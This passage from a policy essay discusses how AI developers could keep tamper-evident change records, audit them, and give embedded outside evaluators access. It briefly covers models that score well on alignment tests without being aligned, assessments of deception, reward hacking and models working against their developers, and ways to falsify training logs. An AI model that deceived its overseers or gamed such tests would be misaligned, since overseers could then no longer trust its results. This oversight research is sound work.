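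The plan's acceptance criteria could set minimum scores on tests for the most serious foreseeable harms, such as failing to send a stroke patient to the hospital, and forbid the release of any version that falls below one of them. The more tests there are, the more likely an acceptable version is to fail one by chance. If there are 100 independent tests, and a version that is no worse than the last has a 5% chance of failing each through bad luck, it has a more than 99% chance of failing at least one.

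Larger tests would limit false failures more safely than repeating failed tests. To keep the overall risk of a false failure at 5%, each test may wrongly fail a harmless version only about 0.05% of the time. By the standard formula for non-inferiority tests, this takes roughly twice as many test conversations, which most developers could manage, and makes it no easier for a harmful version to pass.

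Minimum scores work less well for risks that nobody knows how to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make standardized safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. Companies do report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. Cotra is writing about the risk of people losing control of AI, where the science is young. This is less of a problem for the stroke test, because a doctor can read the answers.

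Even experts with access to confidential evidence can disagree about a threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a plan used such a threshold, the developer and an auditor could disagree about whether a release was allowed.

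Frequent changes are easier to handle, because the plan could apply to each release instead of each small adjustment in training. At the pace of GPT-4o's first year, that would mean five full rounds of testing. Companies edit system prompts and filters more often, sometimes in an emergency, so the plan should let them return without waiting for permission to any earlier version that passed testing.

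A regulator that can refuse a plan, as the FDA can, is the hardest element to replace. The EU's AI Office can fine developers and order them to withdraw a model, but it does not approve models in advance. Under California's Senate Bill 53, the attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, so a developer could make its change plan partly enforceable by including it in that framework. But the law addresses catastrophic risks, and the developer could loosen its thresholds before a difficult release. Business customers could add some pressure by refusing versions that do not meet the plan.

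### Auditors inside the company

Without a regulator, a developer's own board is best placed to stop a release, but it needs information from someone other than the managers who want to ship the product. Internal auditors can provide this because they work for the company but report to its board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, explain how this could work at the largest developers. They found little evidence that outside checks extend beyond particular technical claims to how these companies govern themselves.

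Audits can examine the model, the systems around it (such as logging and access controls) or the company's decision-making, including who may approve or override a release. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model to go out of date fastest and cost the most, and findings about decision-making to last longest and cost the least. An audit of the change record mostly concerns systems and decisions, so it could stay useful through several releases.

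The auditors could look for the approval of each checkpoint in service. They could also compare the bills for computing power with the log to find training runs that have no entry. This would help catch discarded runs, which staff have the least reason to record.

An annual audit would come too late for many decisions. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so three could reach users between one audit and the next. They suggest auditing different areas at different frequencies, with some checks running continuously. They add that an outside firm is more independent than an internal team but gives more people access to secrets. A company could compromise by having its own chief auditor bring in outside specialists.

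Internal auditors still depend on the company for their jobs. If the founders also control the board, reporting to it may not protect the auditors much.

### Making the record hard to falsify

An auditor has to know that nobody rewrote the log after the complaint arrived. Ojewale and colleagues use a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also depends on the hash of the entry before it:

*hₙ* = H(*entryₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*)

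H is the hash function. If entry 412 reports a failed safety test and someone changes it to a pass, the entry's hash will no longer match the one stored in entry 413. A simple program can find the mismatch.

A person who controls the whole log can defeat the hash chain by recalculating every hash from entry 412 onward. Deleting the newest entries is easier, because this leaves a shorter but valid chain. To make both kinds of tampering detectable, the company could send the latest hash to an outside timestamping service every day. The hash is only 32 bytes long and does not disclose what the entries contain. An auditor can then tell if anyone has altered or removed entries made before the last hash was sent. But the auditor cannot tell from a hash that an entry was false from the start, or that two managers settled the matter by phone and wrote nothing down.

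A developer can also sign each checkpoint by hashing the weights and signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature. If the developer deposits the signed hash before release, it cannot later give investigators a better-behaved model and claim it is the original. However, a signature does not show how the developer trained the model, and people who use the model online cannot see the weights, so they have to trust that the signed checkpoint is the one answering them.

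Showing that particular data produced particular weights is much harder. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a method called proof-of-learning. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training, along with the data and settings used between them. A verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and checks that it produces nearly the same weights. The weights rarely match exactly because AI chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The verifier therefore has to allow small differences, and later researchers showed that someone can exploit this allowance to pass off a false training history.

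Checking a sample can also miss a brief change. Suppose a developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and secretly alters the data in ten of them. A verifier who repeats 20 segments at random has only an 18% chance of picking any of the altered ones. To reach 95%, the verifier would have to repeat about 260 segments, more than a quarter of the training. This is feasible for a short fine-tune but not for pretraining a large model.

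Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove that it followed a training procedure without revealing the data. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues produced such proofs for an image model with 10 million weights, taking about 15 minutes to prove each training step. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving one step for a model with 70 billion weights would take about 73 days. Even a fast proof would confirm only that the stated data and procedure produced the model's weights, not that the data was lawful or harmless.

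For now, developers can easily afford hash chains, outside timestamps and signed checkpoints. Together, they would prevent most later tampering. To find entries that were false when written, an auditor would have to compare the record with other evidence, such as computing bills, and repeat a few short training runs.

### Reasons to keep less

Developers have reasons to keep less than a complete record, because a complete one contains trade secrets, personal data and evidence that a court could use against them.

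Trade secrets are the easiest to protect, because different people can see different parts of the record. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company publish a signed pointer to a log entry and a few harmless details, such as the version number and hash. Other people can then confirm that the entry exists and has not changed, without being able to read it.

In one hypothetical case, a vendor fine-tunes a model to draft doctors' notes, and a hospital adds its own templates. Months later, staff notice that some patients with abnormal test results received late follow-up. The vendor's training examples may have lacked follow-up instructions, or a new hospital template may have removed them from the notes. Neither organization's change log is enough by itself, but linked entries would let an investigator put both sets of changes on one timeline.

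Protecting users' privacy can conflict with tracing a cause. If the invented assistant company had deleted its users' ratings after 30 days, they would have been gone by October 13. The investigator could still have repeated the reinforcement learning if the company had kept the reward model it trained on those ratings, because the reward model supplies the scores. But nobody could have checked which users gave the ratings or whether a small group had skewed them. Conversations used directly in fine-tuning have no such substitute, because repeating that training requires the conversations themselves.

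Ojewale and colleagues' software can store hashes of conversations instead of the text. The company could then confirm that the sister's copy of the conversation was genuine by checking that it produced the same hash, without having kept the text. Hashing protects long messages better than short ones, because someone with access to the log could guess a short message and check whether its hash matched. The researchers also worry about surveillance of employees and recommend recording who reads the log.

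Liability is the most serious obstacle. In a lawsuit, the engineer's note of August 12 and the testers' comments would probably be the strongest evidence against the company, so a cautious manager might tell staff to raise such concerns in person. Courts can penalize a company for destroying evidence, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to write a concern down. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, has the same limitation. A court can presume that a product was defective if the company withholds relevant evidence, but the company has to disclose only the evidence it has.

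Device law makes design records compulsory. A manufacturer with no record of its design tests has broken the rules even if its product is safe, so omitting a record carries a legal risk too. A similar duty for general-purpose models would work best for entries that software can write. It would be less effective at getting employees to record dissent, because an inspector can see that a test result is missing but not that an employee kept quiet.

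To encourage candor, a 2005 federal law keeps much of the safety analysis that American hospitals send to approved patient safety organizations out of court, but it does not protect the original medical records. A similar law could cover AI developers, protecting their analysis after an incident but not the training log, test results or objections from before the release. Protecting the earlier records as well might make employees more candid, but an injured person could then lose the evidence needed to prove a case.

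### Models that others fine-tune

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model without telling the developer. The original record then covers only part of the model's history. Someone who fine-tunes the model could continue the record by adding the hash of the parent checkpoint and the new data and settings, but few who fine-tune have a legal duty to do so. Most fine-tunes use far less compute than the EU's threshold for taking on a developer's duties.

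Sites that host models could require this information with each upload. That would cover openly shared models, which probably include many of the most widely used ones, but not a model that someone fine-tunes on a private computer to write scam messages. Comparing weights can often show which public model a file came from, but it doesn't show who changed it or what data they used.

Published weights also help investigators, because anyone can keep an exact copy of the version that caused harm, even after a company retires it. If the original developer also publishes its training data, as the Allen Institute for AI does for OLMo, outsiders can search the data and repeat parts of the training. Customers of a closed model usually have neither the weights nor the data, however good the developer's private record is.

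### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators have usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught several recent incidents, including one involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because the problems arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator cannot learn about by questioning the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has an interest in winning this kind of work, but its argument fits the worked example, where someone with only the final version 8 could have shown that it praised dangerous decisions but not why.

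Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, which may make it harder for Accenture to criticize Anthropic.

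In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, including customer data, model architecture and legally privileged material. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. The privilege exception could matter after an injury, because a company that discusses a bad test result mainly through its lawyers may be able to keep those discussions out of a report.

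Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. As an example of sensitive material, it cites information about training, which is what an investigator tracing a behavior needs most.

A METR study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows how redaction can limit what readers see. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),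 but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers.

For that study, Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, a broader scope than the categories it announced in October, but METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and describe the ones that mattered. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and that an outsider examined it, but they cannot check the reasoning themselves.

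OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. Terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) say they may see checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data, depending on the assessment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The table shows the subjects of the first assessments.

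| Assessor | Subject | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of training interventions |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records |
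| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Apollo Research's work comes closest to an audit of a training record. Among other claims, it will examine the claim that training did not give models an incentive to undermine their developers' control. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions its staff will work under.

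Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but also thinks the pilot falls short of the promise. Limited access may be enough for a study with a fixed subject, but it is a poor fit for an investigation because nobody knows at the start which data set or reward will matter.

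Apollo's publication terms make written records especially important. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report a refusal to confirm. Under such terms, an assessor who heard from a tester that version 8 had seemed too agreeable might be unable to publish that. If the tester's August 24 comment were in the log, the assessor could establish it without the company's confirmation.
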